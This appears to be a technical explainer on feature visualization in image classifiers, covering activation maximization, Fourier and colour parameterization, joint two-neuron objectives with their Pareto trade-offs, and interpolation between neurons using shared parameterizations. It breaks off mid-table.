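# Joint objectives, neuron interpolation and faceted visualization in image models

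## How an image is optimized to show what one neuron responds to

Feature visualization, which many papers call activation maximization, is a technique for studying neural networks that process images. A researcher picks some part of a network, starts from an image of random noise, and changes the image little by little until that part responds strongly. The finished image is evidence of what the part detects. Researchers can also search a photo collection for images that produce a strong response, but those photos also contain whatever usually appears beside the thing the part detects. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued in *Feature Visualization* (2017) that optimization helps separate the causes of a response from things that merely accompany them.

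Most optimized images show what a single unit of the network responds to. Researchers have also optimized images to excite two units together, or to excite one unit while resembling a face or a piece of text. These combined images are easier to misread. They all use the single-unit procedure, but add a term to the objective or store the image differently.

### Neurons, channels and activation space

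An image network computes in layers. The first layer takes in the pixels, and each later layer takes in the numbers the previous one produced. In a convolutional network, a layer consists of many small learned filters. The network applies every filter at every position of the layer's input, so each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel. A neuron is one entry in that grid, meaning one filter at one position, and its value is the neuron's activation. In the literature, however, "neuron 476 of layer mixed4a" nearly always means all of channel 476, and most work on combined visualizations also uses "neuron" to mean a whole channel.

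The layer name mixed4a comes from InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, the network used in most of the early work. InceptionV1 is a classifier trained to sort the photographs of the ImageNet dataset into a thousand categories. It has around 10,000 neurons (in the loose sense), according to Distill, the online journal where much of this research appeared. Mixed4a is near the middle of the network. According to Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short summary of the longer article, the early layers detect edges, and later layers detect textures, then patterns, then parts of objects and whole objects.

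At any one position, a layer with 500 channels produces 500 numbers. One can treat these as the coordinates of a point in a space with 500 axes, called the layer's activation space. Each neuron is an axis, and a mixture such as "equal parts of neuron 476 and neuron 460" is a direction between two axes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe conflicting earlier findings about whether the axes are special. One group found random directions just as meaningful as single neurons, while another found single neurons interpretable more often. In their own experience, random directions often seem interpretable, but at a lower rate than single neurons. Neurons are therefore a reasonable place to start, though they may not be the network's natural units.

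### The objective and the ascent

To optimize an image one needs a single number to increase. Write $a_{ijk}(x)$ for the activation of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$ when the network receives image $x$, and let the channel's grid have $H$ rows and $W$ columns. The channel objective is the mean over all positions:

$$J_k(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} a_{ijk}(x)$$

The channel objective, which maximizes a channel's mean activation across the image, is the default in Lucent, a software library for making such images. The *Native Objectives* page of Lucent's documentation explains that a filter works the same way everywhere in the image, so a feature raises the mean wherever it appears, and the best image repeats it. Forty eyes in a channel visualization are therefore not evidence that the neuron prefers many eyes to one. The alternative is the neuron objective, which uses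 $a_{ijk}$ at only one position, by default the centre, and should produce a single instance of the feature.

The ascent itself is short to describe. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, and only the image changes. For a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, that means 49,152 adjustable numbers. A run goes as follows:

1. Fill the image with faint random noise. For an image stored as pixels, Lucent draws each value from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01.
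2. Pass the image through the network and compute $J_k(x)$.
3. Work backwards through the network to get the gradient $\nabla_x J_k$, which holds one number for every pixel and colour: how fast the objective would rise if that value rose slightly.
4. Move the image a small step in that direction, $x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x J_k(x)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
5. Return to step 2.

Lucid, the older library that Lucent draws on, repeats this loop 512 times by default. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran it 2,560 times for their published images, with a step size of 0.05 and Adam, a common optimizer that adapts the step for each variable. According to Lucid's notebook, the published images look more saturated because of the longer runs. InceptionV1 replaces negative activations with zero (the ReLU operation). Where the output is stuck at zero, the gradient is also zero, so it doesn't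 indicate how to change the image. Lucid's examples avoid this by reading the activation just before the ReLU.

Repeated runs produce slightly different scores. Lucid's notebooks contain three separate runs on channel 476 of mixed4a with essentially the same settings, and after 512 steps the objective was 1,151, 1,235 and 1,281. The starting noise and the random disturbances that the library applies during optimization differ each time. Chance alone can therefore produce a gap of about a tenth between two scores, which matters when comparing a neuron's score in a combined image with its score in an image optimized for that neuron alone.

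### Why plain ascent produces noise

The loop above fails when run on raw pixels without further precautions. The objective rises, but the image fills with high-frequency speckle that means nothing to a person. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert compare the result to an optical illusion for the network and connect it with adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberately chosen changes that cause a network to misclassify them. Running the loop for longer brings out some of what the neuron actually detects, but the speckle still dominates.

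The cause of the speckle is only partly understood. Many layers shrink their input by moving a filter two positions at a time or by pooling neighbouring values into one. Some pixels then feed into more of the later computation than their neighbours do, so the gradient has a checkerboard pattern, and each optimization step adds that pattern to the image. The network's general fragility also seems to contribute. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, note that the speckle appears less often in networks that are robust to adversarial examples.

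Penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurring the image at every step, reduces the noise but also suppresses real edges, which are high-frequency features too. The usual method instead changes how the optimizer updates the image and requires the image to keep activating the neuron under small random transformations.

**Fourier parameterization.** Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations to pixel-fine ripples, and the Fourier transform converts between the pixels and the strengths of those waves. Instead of adjusting pixels, the optimizer adjusts a set of coefficients $z$, from which the code computes the image:

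$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, and $w$ is a fixed list of scale factors, large for low frequencies and small for high ones, multiplied in one by one. The effect follows from the chain rule. At frequency $f$ the gradient with respect to $z_f$ carries a factor $w_f$, and turning the coefficient back into an image multiplies by $w_f$ again, so a plain gradient step changes the image at that frequency in proportion to $w_f^2$. If $w_f$ falls as $1/f$, which roughly matches natural photographs, a ripple ten times finer grows a hundred times more slowly under the same gradient. (With Adam, which evens out the step sizes, the handicap is closer to tenfold.)

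Every image $x$ can still be produced by some $z$, but the optimizer takes a different path and is therefore likely to reach a different peak. Fine detail can still form where the gradient consistently favours it. The optimizer also progresses faster. In Lucid's introductory tutorial, 512 steps on channel 2 of mixed4a reached 809 with raw pixels and 1,191 with the Fourier form and decorrelated colours. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not settle whether the new coordinates only speed up the optimization or also constrain where it ends.

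In photographs, the red, green and blue values at a pixel tend to rise and fall together, and the Fourier transform does not remove this correlation. Colour decorrelation removes it by measuring the correlation in the training images and optimizing three combinations of red, green and blue that vary independently. A fixed matrix converts these back to red, green and blue values, and a squashing function then keeps every value within the displayable range.

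**Random shifts.** Before each step the code moves the image by a few random pixels, and often rotates and rescales it slightly. The quantity to maximize becomes an average over such transformations $\tau$:

$$\max_z\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[J_k(\tau(x))\big]$$

A checkerboard with a period of two pixels becomes its negative when it shifts by one pixel, so its contributions tend to cancel over many steps. The same shift barely affects a curve sixty pixels across. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, scaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8, and cropped the padding.

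These protections lower the activation. In the same Lucid tutorial, channel 476 reached 2,420 without any transformations, 1,853 with a two-pixel jitter, and 1,196 with a heavy mix of shifts, rotations and rescaling. Some of that drop occurs because the library scores the image after transforming it. Even so, the least protected run scored highest, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a better visualization, and scores are comparable only between runs with identical settings.

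Fel and colleagues report that this recipe fails on large modern classifiers, however many transformations one adds. They computed visualizations for all thousand ImageNet classes of a vision transformer, a newer type of network, and found far more high-frequency energy in them than in real photographs. They did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG. Their fix, MACO, holds the strength of each wave in the image at its average over natural images and lets the optimizer change only the waves' positions (their phase).

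The 2017 recipe is still used for many purposes. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied its Fourier and colour components to a model that predicts human brain activity from video. Their optimized image for the brain's face area produced a predicted response of 0.339, against 0.080 for a photograph of a face. The image contained eyes, noses and mouths, but its score was about four times the photograph's, which shows how far the optimization moves beyond ordinary inputs. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat this as a basic defect of seeking a maximum. They instead use an image-generating diffusion model to sample from natural images, with extra weight on those that activate the feature. Their pictures stay closer to photographs, but as with earlier generator-based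 methods, the viewer cannot be sure which details came from the network under study and which from the generator.

### When one neuron has several answers

A clean image can still mislead because it is only one image. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) give the example of a classifier's "grocery store" neuron, which must respond both to rows of produce and to a storefront seen from the car park. Each of these visually distinct kinds of image is a facet of the neuron. The objective $J_k$ does not specify a facet, so different regions of the image may develop toward different ones, producing a jumble of colours and fragments that matches no real scene. Nguyen and colleagues separated the facets by starting each run from the average of 15 similar training photographs rather than from noise. Changing the starting noise reliably changes the layout, but it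 is not a dependable way to separate facets, since an early study they cite found that different random starts usually led to the same final image.

Produce and storefronts are related, but a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. The standard example is unit 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and that no subtle resemblance between cats and cars explains this. The 2017 article had described the same unit as responding to cats, foxes and cars. People make such lists by looking at pictures, and whether they consider a neuron many-faceted or polysemantic depends on whether they can name something that the inputs share.

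That line is harder to draw in CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021. InceptionV1 learned from a fixed list of categories, whereas CLIP learned from images and text gathered from the internet. One half of CLIP processes images, the other half processes text, and training teaches them to produce matching outputs for an image and its caption. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the image half and found multimodal neurons, which respond to one concept in several forms. Neuron 244 in one of the CLIP models responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings of the character, and to an image of the written word "spider". By contrast, a person detector in InceptionV1 responds to photographed faces but not significantly to drawings or text. In a sample of 50 neurons from CLIP's last convolutional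 layer, they judged 76 per cent interpretable and another 18 per cent polysemantic with interpretable facets.

A single optimized image cannot adequately show how a neuron like number 244 responds to a photograph, a drawing and a word. To show a neuron's response within one kind of image, such as faces only or text only, Goh and colleagues added a term from a linear classifier to the objective. A network never uses one neuron alone, so researchers also visualize pairs of neurons. The simplest way to try to make an image that excites both neurons is to add their objectives. A series of images can also show the transition from one neuron to another, as in the Google Research summary, where a row of six images leads from a neuron for artistic patterns to one for lizard eyes.

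## Adding the objectives of two neurons

Let $J_A(x)$ and $J_B(x)$ be the channel objectives of neurons A and B. The ascent runs as it does for one neuron, but the quantity to maximize is now a joint objective:

$$J(x) = \alpha J_A(x) + \beta J_B(x)$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive and usually both 1. Each step moves the image along $\alpha\nabla_x J_A + \beta\nabla_x J_B$. The two gradients reinforce each other at pixels where the same change would raise both activations. If a change would raise one activation and lower the other, the gradients partly cancel, and the larger weighted gradient determines whether the pixel value increases or decreases.

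Lucid and Lucent both let the user add objectives with a plus sign. The joint example in Lucent's introductory guide omits the layer name, which the channel function requires. An objective in Lucent normally applies to every image in a batch, but the user can also tie each objective to a different image, and the sum then produces several separate visualizations in parallel. Those images share a score, but they don't show how the neurons combine.

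The standard example comes from *Feature Visualization*, where Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added the objectives of a "black and white" neuron and a "mosaic" neuron and obtained a black-and-white version of the mosaic. They compared this to arithmetic with word vectors. In Word2Vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

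Adding neurons is similar to adding word vectors, but the result is used differently. Adding word vectors gives a point, and one looks up the nearest word, whereas adding two neurons gives a direction, and the optimizer searches for an image that lies as far as possible along it. That image might excite both neurons, or it might excite one very strongly and the other hardly at all. The addition alone did not guarantee the black-and-white mosaic, so the mosaic is evidence about those two neurons.

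### Why the sum is a direction

Suppose that A and B are channels of the same layer. Write $\mathbf{a}_{ij}(x)$ for the vector of all the layer's activations at row $i$ and column $j$, and $\mathbf{e}_A$ and $\mathbf{e}_B$ for the two neurons' axes in activation space. Both channel objectives are means over the same grid, so one can add them position by position:

$$\alpha J_A + \beta J_B = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\big(\alpha\, a_{ijA} + \beta\, a_{ijB}\big) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a}_{ij}, \qquad \mathbf{v} = \alpha\,\mathbf{e}_A + \beta\,\mathbf{e}_B$$

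The vector $\mathbf{v}$ has the coordinates $(\alpha, \beta)$ on the two neurons' axes and zero on all the others. Maximizing the weighted sum is the same as maximizing the layer's mean activation along $\mathbf{v}$. Doubling both weights doubles the score without changing which image is best, so only their ratio matters, and equal weights point halfway between the axes. (Changing the ratio from image to image gives an interpolation.)

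The derivation works for any number of channels. The channel-weight objective in Lucent takes one weight for every channel of a layer, so a vector with two nonzero entries reproduces the sum. A negative weight on B gives a difference, which is high for images that excite A and suppress B.

The network can also use a direction within one layer. Each filter in the next layer computes weighted sums of the current layer's channels, so a single later neuron could compute the combination $(\alpha, \beta)$ directly. However, its inputs would be the values after the ReLU, whereas Lucid's examples optimize the values before it. If an image pushes B far below zero, B substantially lowers the sum of the values before the ReLU but contributes zero to the sum of the values after it.

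Gradient ascent can also increase the sum of two neurons' objectives when the neurons are in different layers. The documentation page *Channel Algebra*, for example, adds and subtracts channels from two layers of InceptionV3, a successor of InceptionV1. But the two neurons are axes of different spaces, so no vector $\mathbf{v}$ in either space represents the pair. The spaces can be combined into a larger one, but its coordinates can't vary independently, because the deeper layer's values are nonlinear functions of the shallower layer's values. The two layers' grids may also differ in size, in which case their values can't be added position by position.

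The notebook for the 2017 article, which runs on Lucid, lists six suggested neurons for the first slot (among them "B/W", "frames" and "large fluffy") and six for the second (among them "art", "lattices" and "bird beaks"). Only five of the 36 possible pairs lie within a single layer. The other 31 combine neurons from different layers, which have separate activation spaces, so "adding directions in activation space" describes them only figuratively.

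### Which pairs of activations an image can produce

A joint run ends with two activations, and it helps to plot them as a point, with $J_A$ on the horizontal axis and $J_B$ on the vertical. Every image gives one such point. The achievable set contains the points of all the images in the allowed class $\mathcal{X}$:

$$\mathcal{S} = \{\,(J_A(x),\, J_B(x)) : x \in \mathcal{X}\,\}$$

All points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line of slope $-\alpha/\beta$. Maximizing the total means sliding this line up and to the right until just before it leaves $\mathcal{S}$. The last point it touches belongs to the best image. That point may lie anywhere along the outer edge, including at an end where one neuron barely responds. The question in Google's summary of *Feature Visualization* is which images make both neurons fire, to different extents. Maximizing the sum instead finds the image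 with the largest total.

The total does not show how strongly each neuron activated, but it can sometimes be used to set bounds. In a Lucid tutorial, channels 476 and 465 of mixed4a reached 1,151 and 1,785 when optimized alone, and their sum reached 2,312 when they were optimized together. If channel 465 can contribute at most about 1,785, then channel 476 must have contributed at least 527, or 46 per cent of the value it reached alone. By the same reasoning, channel 465 contributed at least 1,161. These bounds are approximate because results vary by chance between runs and a run may stop short of the true maximum, but both neurons very probably fired.

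The run in the 2017 article's notebook is weaker evidence that both neurons were active. The "large fluffy" neuron from mixed4b reached 791 alone, the "art" neuron (476 again) reached 1,147 alone, and the sum reached 1,273. The "art" neuron had scored as high as 1,281 in another solo run, so it could account for the whole total. Determining whether both neurons contributed would require recording each activation separately.

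In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) kept such a record for a model that predicts brain activity from images. They added the mean predicted responses of two brain regions, and in the example they show, the responses of an early visual area and the face area both rose during optimization. They also scored the finished images with a second predictive model that was not used to make them, and its curves followed the first model's. They describe the example as showing good behaviour, so it does not indicate how often adding the responses of two regions raises both.

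### Why one neuron often wins

*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026) sets out known theorems about which points a weighted sum can find. It applies them to the design of mechanical structures, where the aims might be low weight and high stiffness. The paper minimizes its objectives, but the results also apply to maximizing activations if the signs are reversed. With positive weights, the point with the highest weighted sum is always efficient, meaning that no other achievable point improves one activation without lowering the other. But a weighted sum can find every efficient point only if the outer edge of the set bulges outward. If the edge has a dent, the sliding line touches the edge on either side of the dent and never reaches the points inside it, whatever the line's slope.

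*ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on an interface for problems of this kind, describes the same limit in terms of the convex hull, which is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around the achievable set. A weighted sum finds only points on that band. If the whole edge of the set bends inward, it finds only the two extreme solutions, as the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains. For a pair of neurons, every choice of weights then gives either an image of A or an image of B, even if images with a moderate amount of both exist.

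*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) describes a method that produces the image with a generator, a separate network trained to output realistic pictures, and optimizes the generator's input. Simply adding an objective for a second neuron often let one neuron dominate the search. In the paper's example, if the "bell pepper" neuron is easier to activate than the "candle" neuron, the result is purely a bell pepper.

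A difference in scale is enough to make the optimized image show only one neuron's feature, because the neuron with larger activations counts for more in the sum. It is also enough for the edge of the set of achievable activation pairs to bend inward. Changing the weights fixes the first problem but not the second, where the image jumps from all pepper to all candle at some ratio of the weights.

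The theorems are about the best possible image, but gradient ascent finds only a local peak. According to *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), an image objective probably has many such peaks, and which one a run reaches depends on the region where it starts. De Weer and colleagues found that the trade-off curves for their structures consisted of segments from several local curves, sometimes with gaps between them. A single run that produces no candles is therefore weak evidence that peppers and candles cannot appear together.

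The edge of the set also depends on which images are allowed. *Evolution of Images with Diversity and Constraints Using a Generator Network* (Neumann, Pyromallis and Alexander, 2018) searched for images with extreme values of simple measures such as colour saturation, using one generator trained on faces and another trained on butterflies. Saturation ranged from 0.33 to 0.35 among the faces and from 0.12 to 0.59 among the butterflies.

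Neumann and colleagues then pushed pairs of measures toward all four combinations of high and low, and plotted the four resulting images as the corners of a quadrilateral that roughly outlines the achievable set. Contrast and saturation could vary independently, but contrast and smoothness conflicted, as expected from their definitions. The search also had trouble making an image both saturated and symmetric, although such images are clearly possible. Neumann and colleagues suggest that the combination may have been rare in the training photographs. A conflict between two neurons in a generator's images could have the same cause.

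In *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*, Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) used an objective designed to directly probe the bounds of the achievable set for neurons in InceptionV1.

### Sharing a position or splitting the image

A channel objective averages over many positions, so two features can both appear in an image without appearing in the same place. An invented example shows when the sum of two objectives favours keeping the features in separate positions and when it favours having them share positions. Suppose a position devoted entirely to feature A gives A an activation of 10 and B an activation of 0, and a position devoted entirely to B does the reverse. A position shared by both features gives each an activation of $s$.

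If $s = 4$, a shared position contributes 8 to the total and an unshared one contributes 10. The sum is then highest when the features stay apart or when only one of them appears. If $s = 6$, a shared position contributes 12, and the best image is a blend throughout. Now let a fraction $p$ of the positions show only A, a fraction $q$ only B, and the remaining fraction $r$ both. The mean total is

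$$J = 10(p + q) + 2sr = 10 + (2s - 10)\,r$$

The joint objective is linear in $r$, so the best value of $r$ is either 0 or 1. The features blend everywhere if $s$ is above 5, half of what each neuron achieves alone, and nowhere if it is below. With unequal neurons and weights, blending gives a higher objective when $\alpha s_A + \beta s_B$ exceeds the larger of $\alpha m_A$ and $\beta m_B$, where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the activations at unshared positions.

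Below the switch, $p$ and $q$ drop out of the formula. An image split evenly between A and B has mean activations of (5, 5), and an image with only A has (10, 0). Both total 10, so whether B appears at all may depend on the starting noise. With even a slight imbalance, such as A reaching 10.5 alone and B reaching 10, the image with the highest total contains no B.

In practice, positions are less independent than this because neighbouring neurons respond to overlapping patches of the image. A border between an A region and a B region therefore reduces activation on both sides, which favours large regions or a single feature. A feature may also need more room than one position provides.

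### Choosing the objective

The person making the image has to decide where to measure the activations, whether to rescale them, and how to combine them. These decisions affect one another.

**Whole channel or single position.** The whole-channel objective is easier to optimize and shows textures well. It suits the black-and-white mosaic, since colour and pattern can both fill an image. But it also lets two incompatible features appear together in different parts of the image. Measuring both neurons at the same position greatly limits this, so it is the better way to test whether two features can coincide. A neuron deep in the network still responds to a wide patch, so A's feature may sit on the left of the patch and B's on the right, but both neurons must be active at the same point of the grid.

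**Raw or normalized activations.** Equal weights are rarely neutral. In the Lucid tutorial, one per cent of channel 465's solo maximum is worth 17.9 points and one per cent of channel 476's is worth 11.5, so the plain sum values the same relative gain in 465 about one and a half times as much. Dividing each activation by its solo maximum, $M_A$ or $M_B$, corrects this:

$$\hat{J}(x) = \frac{J_A(x)}{M_A} + \frac{J_B(x)}{M_B}$$

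Within one layer, the normalized objective is still a direction, with $\alpha = 1/M_A$ and $\beta = 1/M_B$. Normalizing requires extra solo runs with the same settings as the joint run. For example, using channel 476's score from a run without random transformations would roughly halve that neuron's weight. Averaging several solo runs is safer than using one.

Raw activations are better for studying the network's computation. The next layer multiplies raw values by its learned weights, so a neuron with small activations may have less effect on it. An optimized maximum can also be far above any activation a photograph produces, which makes it a poor measure of the neuron's ordinary range.

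**Sum, product or minimum.** The sum is simple and smooth, and within a layer it has a clear meaning as a direction. For a result in which both neurons must fire, the product $J_A J_B$ is stricter, because it is zero whenever either activation is zero. Its gradient shows how it works:

$$\nabla (J_A J_B) = J_B\,\nabla J_A + J_A\,\nabla J_B$$

When the objective is the product of the activations of neurons A and B, each neuron's gradient is weighted by the other's activation. If A is strong and B is weak, the gradient therefore mostly favors increasing B. Multiplying all of A's activations by a positive constant doesn't change which image is best, so the product doesn't require normalizing each neuron by the maximum it reaches when optimized alone.

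The product of two strongly negative activations is large and positive, so maximizing the product of pre-ReLU values can make both activations more negative. Using post-ReLU values avoids this, but a neuron that starts at zero gives no gradient, so it may help to maximize the plain sum for some steps first. Lucent's documentation lists multiplication among the ways to combine objectives, but its channel objective is minus the mean activation, which the library minimizes. Multiplying two of these objectives cancels the minus signs and gives $J_A J_B$, and minimizing that would push positive activations back toward zero. A product in Lucent therefore needs a custom objective with a minus sign in front.

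Neumann and colleagues also used a product, but to raise two measures $f$ and $g$, both on a scale from 0 to 1, they minimized $(1-f)(1-g)$ times a penalty for unrealistic images. That expression becomes small as soon as one of the two measures is close to 1, so it can reward a single extreme value, whereas maximizing $fg$ favors images for which both measures are high.

Maximizing the minimum, $\min(J_A/M_A,\; J_B/M_B)$, optimizes only whichever neuron has the lower normalized activation. Dividing by the solo maxima is necessary because otherwise the neuron with the smaller range would always be the lower one. This is known as the Chebyshev objective, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, here $(M_A, M_B)$. A's relative shortfall is $1 - J_A/M_A$, so minimizing the largest shortfall is the same as maximizing the smallest normalized activation.

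This objective can reach points that no weighted sum can. According to a theorem in *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (2023), every trade-off at which no alternative improves all the aims at once can be reached with some choice of weights, including those on inward-curving parts of the trade-off curve. The drawback, which *Multi-objective variational curves* (2023) notes for a related problem, is that the objective is not smooth. Where the two activations are equal, the gradient switches abruptly from one neuron to the other, and the image can jitter between them.

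A smoothed version of the Chebyshev objective blends the two neurons' gradients where their terms are nearly equal. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn to allocate resources, found that a smoothed Chebyshev objective was the most robust of those it tested when the trade-off curve bent strongly inward. Those systems had to estimate the ideal point as they went, but for a pair of neurons, optimizing each one alone provides it.

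The table compares the objectives on five invented images, for a pepper neuron with a solo maximum of 20 and a candle neuron with a solo maximum of 12.

| Image | Pepper, candle | Raw sum | Normalized sum | Product | Normalized minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepper only | 20, 0 | 20 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Candle only | 0, 12 | 12 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Image split in half | 10, 6 | 16 | 1.00 | 60 | 0.50 |
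| Good blend | 11, 8 | 19 | 1.22 | 88 | 0.55 |
| Poor blend | 9, 5 | 14 | 0.87 | 45 | 0.42 |

The raw sum is highest for the pepper alone, even though a good blend exists. Normalizing is enough to make the good blend score highest. If only the poor blend is possible, the normalized sum is again tied between the split image and the two pure ones, while the product and the minimum are both highest for the split image. These two objectives ensure that both neurons fire, but not that the features combine. The poor blend scores highest only when the neurons are measured at a single position, where the image can't be split.

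*Synthesizing the preferred inputs* uses a compromise between the sum and the minimum. It adds a penalty for unequal activations, with strength $\gamma$, so that the part of the objective concerned with the two neurons becomes

$$J_A + J_B - \gamma\,|J_A - J_B| = (1-\gamma)(J_A + J_B) + 2\gamma\,\min(J_A, J_B)$$

The right-hand side follows because $J_A + J_B - |J_A - J_B|$ is twice the smaller activation. The objective is the plain sum at $\gamma = 0$ and twice the minimum at $\gamma = 1$. Above 1, raising the stronger activation lowers the score, so the optimizer will reduce it toward the weaker one. Because the penalty compares raw activations, it is suitable mainly for neurons with similar activation ranges.

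One can also maximize A while requiring B to stay above a threshold, such as half the maximum it reaches when optimized alone. De Weer and colleagues show that this method can reach any efficient point with the right threshold. If the threshold is too high, no image satisfies it. The result is easy to describe, since it is the strongest A obtainable at a stated level of B.

### What the finished image can mean

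With the penalty, *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* found a wide variety of results for pairs of output neurons, each representing one ImageNet category.

Some pairs produced blends. Goldfish plus brambling (a small finch) gave a red brambling, and spider monkey plus brambling gave a yellow spider monkey. In these cases, as in the black-and-white mosaic, one neuron seems to have determined the colour and the other the shape or pattern, so their objectives conflicted little. Gazelle plus brambling gave a bird with horns, which is harder to explain this way. One would expect a blend if two features can each exceed half strength at the same position, but a blend can also arise because the neurons respond to nearly the same thing. One can test for this by measuring neuron B's activation in an image optimized for neuron A alone. If that activation is already high,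 the joint image adds little.

Other pairs appeared side by side, such as a brambling sitting on a dining table. With a whole-channel objective, this may mean that the features compete for the same positions, or that the run settled into that layout early. Repeating the optimization at a single position helps distinguish these two causes. For a bird and a table, a simpler explanation is that they can occupy different parts of an ordinary photograph.

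When only one feature is visible, the first thing to check is the other neuron's activation. It may still be high, because the network can respond to details that people overlook. If it is low, normalizing the activations will show whether a difference in scale was the cause, and rerunning with new starting noise will show whether the result depended on the noise. If one feature still takes over at every ratio of weights, the likely explanation is an inward-bending edge.

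The strangest results contained something that neither neuron had shown alone. American lobster plus candles produced people eating a lobster from a plate, and prison plus candles produced a prison at night. The paper interprets these as new facets of one of the neurons. On this reading, the lobster neuron responds to cooked lobster as well as to the live animal, and the candle objective favoured cooked lobster. That is plausible for categories learned from photographs, since lobsters and candles appear together in photographs of dinners. But a generator trained on photographs has learned the same associations and could have added the diners by itself. If one of the neurons is polysemantic, the second objective may instead have selected one of its unrelated meanings, in which case the new object reveals more about that neuron than about the pair.

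## Interpolating between two neurons with a partly shared image

A joint image shows one compromise between two neurons, at one ratio of weights. An interpolation is a series of such images, called frames, in which the weight moves in steps from neuron A to neuron B. With $n$ frames, frame $i$ has the objective

$$J^{(i)}(x_i) = (1-w_i)\,J_A(x_i) + w_i\,J_B(x_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{i-1}{n-1}$$

and the optimizer maximizes the sum of all $n$ objectives. The first frame is an ordinary visualization of A, the last is one of B, and the frames between them should show how one feature gives way to the other.

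Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made series of this kind for *Feature Visualization* and compared them to interpolation in the latent space of a generative model, the space of inputs from which a generator makes images. The comparison is limited because nearby inputs to a generator usually give similar images, whereas each frame here comes from its own search, and nothing in the sum of objectives links one frame to the next. Neighbouring frames can therefore look quite different for reasons unrelated to their weights. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* explains the remedy in detail, which is to build all the frames partly from the same numbers. This makes a series much easier to read, but it also makes the series look smoother, so anyone judging it needs to know how much of the smoothness comes from the method.

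### Frames optimized separately

Ludwig Schubert, who prepared most of the notebooks for *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, worked through an example in Lucid with two neurons from layer mixed4a of InceptionV1. Neuron 476 is the "art" neuron from the earlier joint runs, and images for neuron 460 contain eyes. Schubert first optimized one image for each neuron. After 512 steps, neuron 476 had reached 1,281 and neuron 460, 1,673.

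He then optimized both images in one batch, with each neuron's objective tied to its own image. The total was 2,811, compared with 2,954 for the two separate runs combined. This difference is within the chance variation between runs.

An interpolation needs more images in the batch and a weight on each term. Schubert used five frames, weighting neurons 476 and 460 at (1, 0), (0.75, 0.25), (0.5, 0.5), (0.25, 0.75) and (0, 1). After 512 steps, the total was 5,701. In the second frame, where neuron 460 has a quarter of the weight, he noticed ovals appear in the art pattern.

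Lucid's `channel_interpolate` function sets up these objectives in one line. Lucent's documentation for its own version specifies a convex combination (the two weights are never negative and add up to 1), with all the weight on the first neuron in the first frame and all of it on the second neuron in the last. Schubert introduced Lucid's function as a shorter way to write the five weights above, so its weights are evenly spaced. For six frames, the weights on the first neuron are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Running the short version for 1,024 steps raised the five-frame total to 6,234.

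The layout changes abruptly between frames when the five images are played as an animation. An eye at the top left of one frame has moved or vanished in the next. To check whether the changing weights were responsible, Schubert optimized five images for neuron 460 alone, using stronger starting noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.01. The five layouts still differed, even though the objective was the same. Neighbouring frames of an interpolation therefore differ in both their weights and their random starting noise, and as Mordvintsev and colleagues point out, the differences in layout obscure the slight differences that come from the objective.

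### Building the frames from common and separate parts

One could simply penalize differences between adjacent frames. Chris Olah developed a different solution, the shared parameterization. Each frame is the sum of a part of its own and a part common to the whole series:

$$P_i = \sigma\big(P_{\text{unique},i} + P_{\text{shared}}\big)$$

Here $P_i$ is the finished frame, and $\sigma$ is the logistic sigmoid, which keeps every pixel value in the displayable range. Each frame has its own full-resolution $P_{\text{unique},i}$, and all frames share $P_{\text{shared}}$, which usually has a lower resolution. The optimizer adjusts both parts at once.

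Schubert built up the common part through three trials, all on six frames with the same interpolation objective:

1. **One full-resolution image for every frame.** With no separate parts, all six frames were identical, and the total was 6,464.
2. **One coarse grid for every frame.** The optimizer could adjust only an 8 by 8 grid of colours, which the code enlarged smoothly to 128 by 128 pixels. The total was 363.
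3. **Two coarse grids, blended along the series.** The code interpolated between two 8 by 8 grids, so the broad colours could change from one end of the series to the other. The total was 449.

The coarse grids barely excite either neuron. They can place a dark patch or a band of colour, but the strokes and eyes that the neurons detect need finer detail. A coarse shared part can therefore set the layout across frames while each frame's own parts produce most of the response.

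The parameterization Schubert finally used has more in common between frames than a coarse layout, however. Its shared part is the sum of six grids:

| Size of the shared grid | Number of versions | Effect along the series |
|---|---|---|
| 64 by 64 | 1 | the same in every frame |
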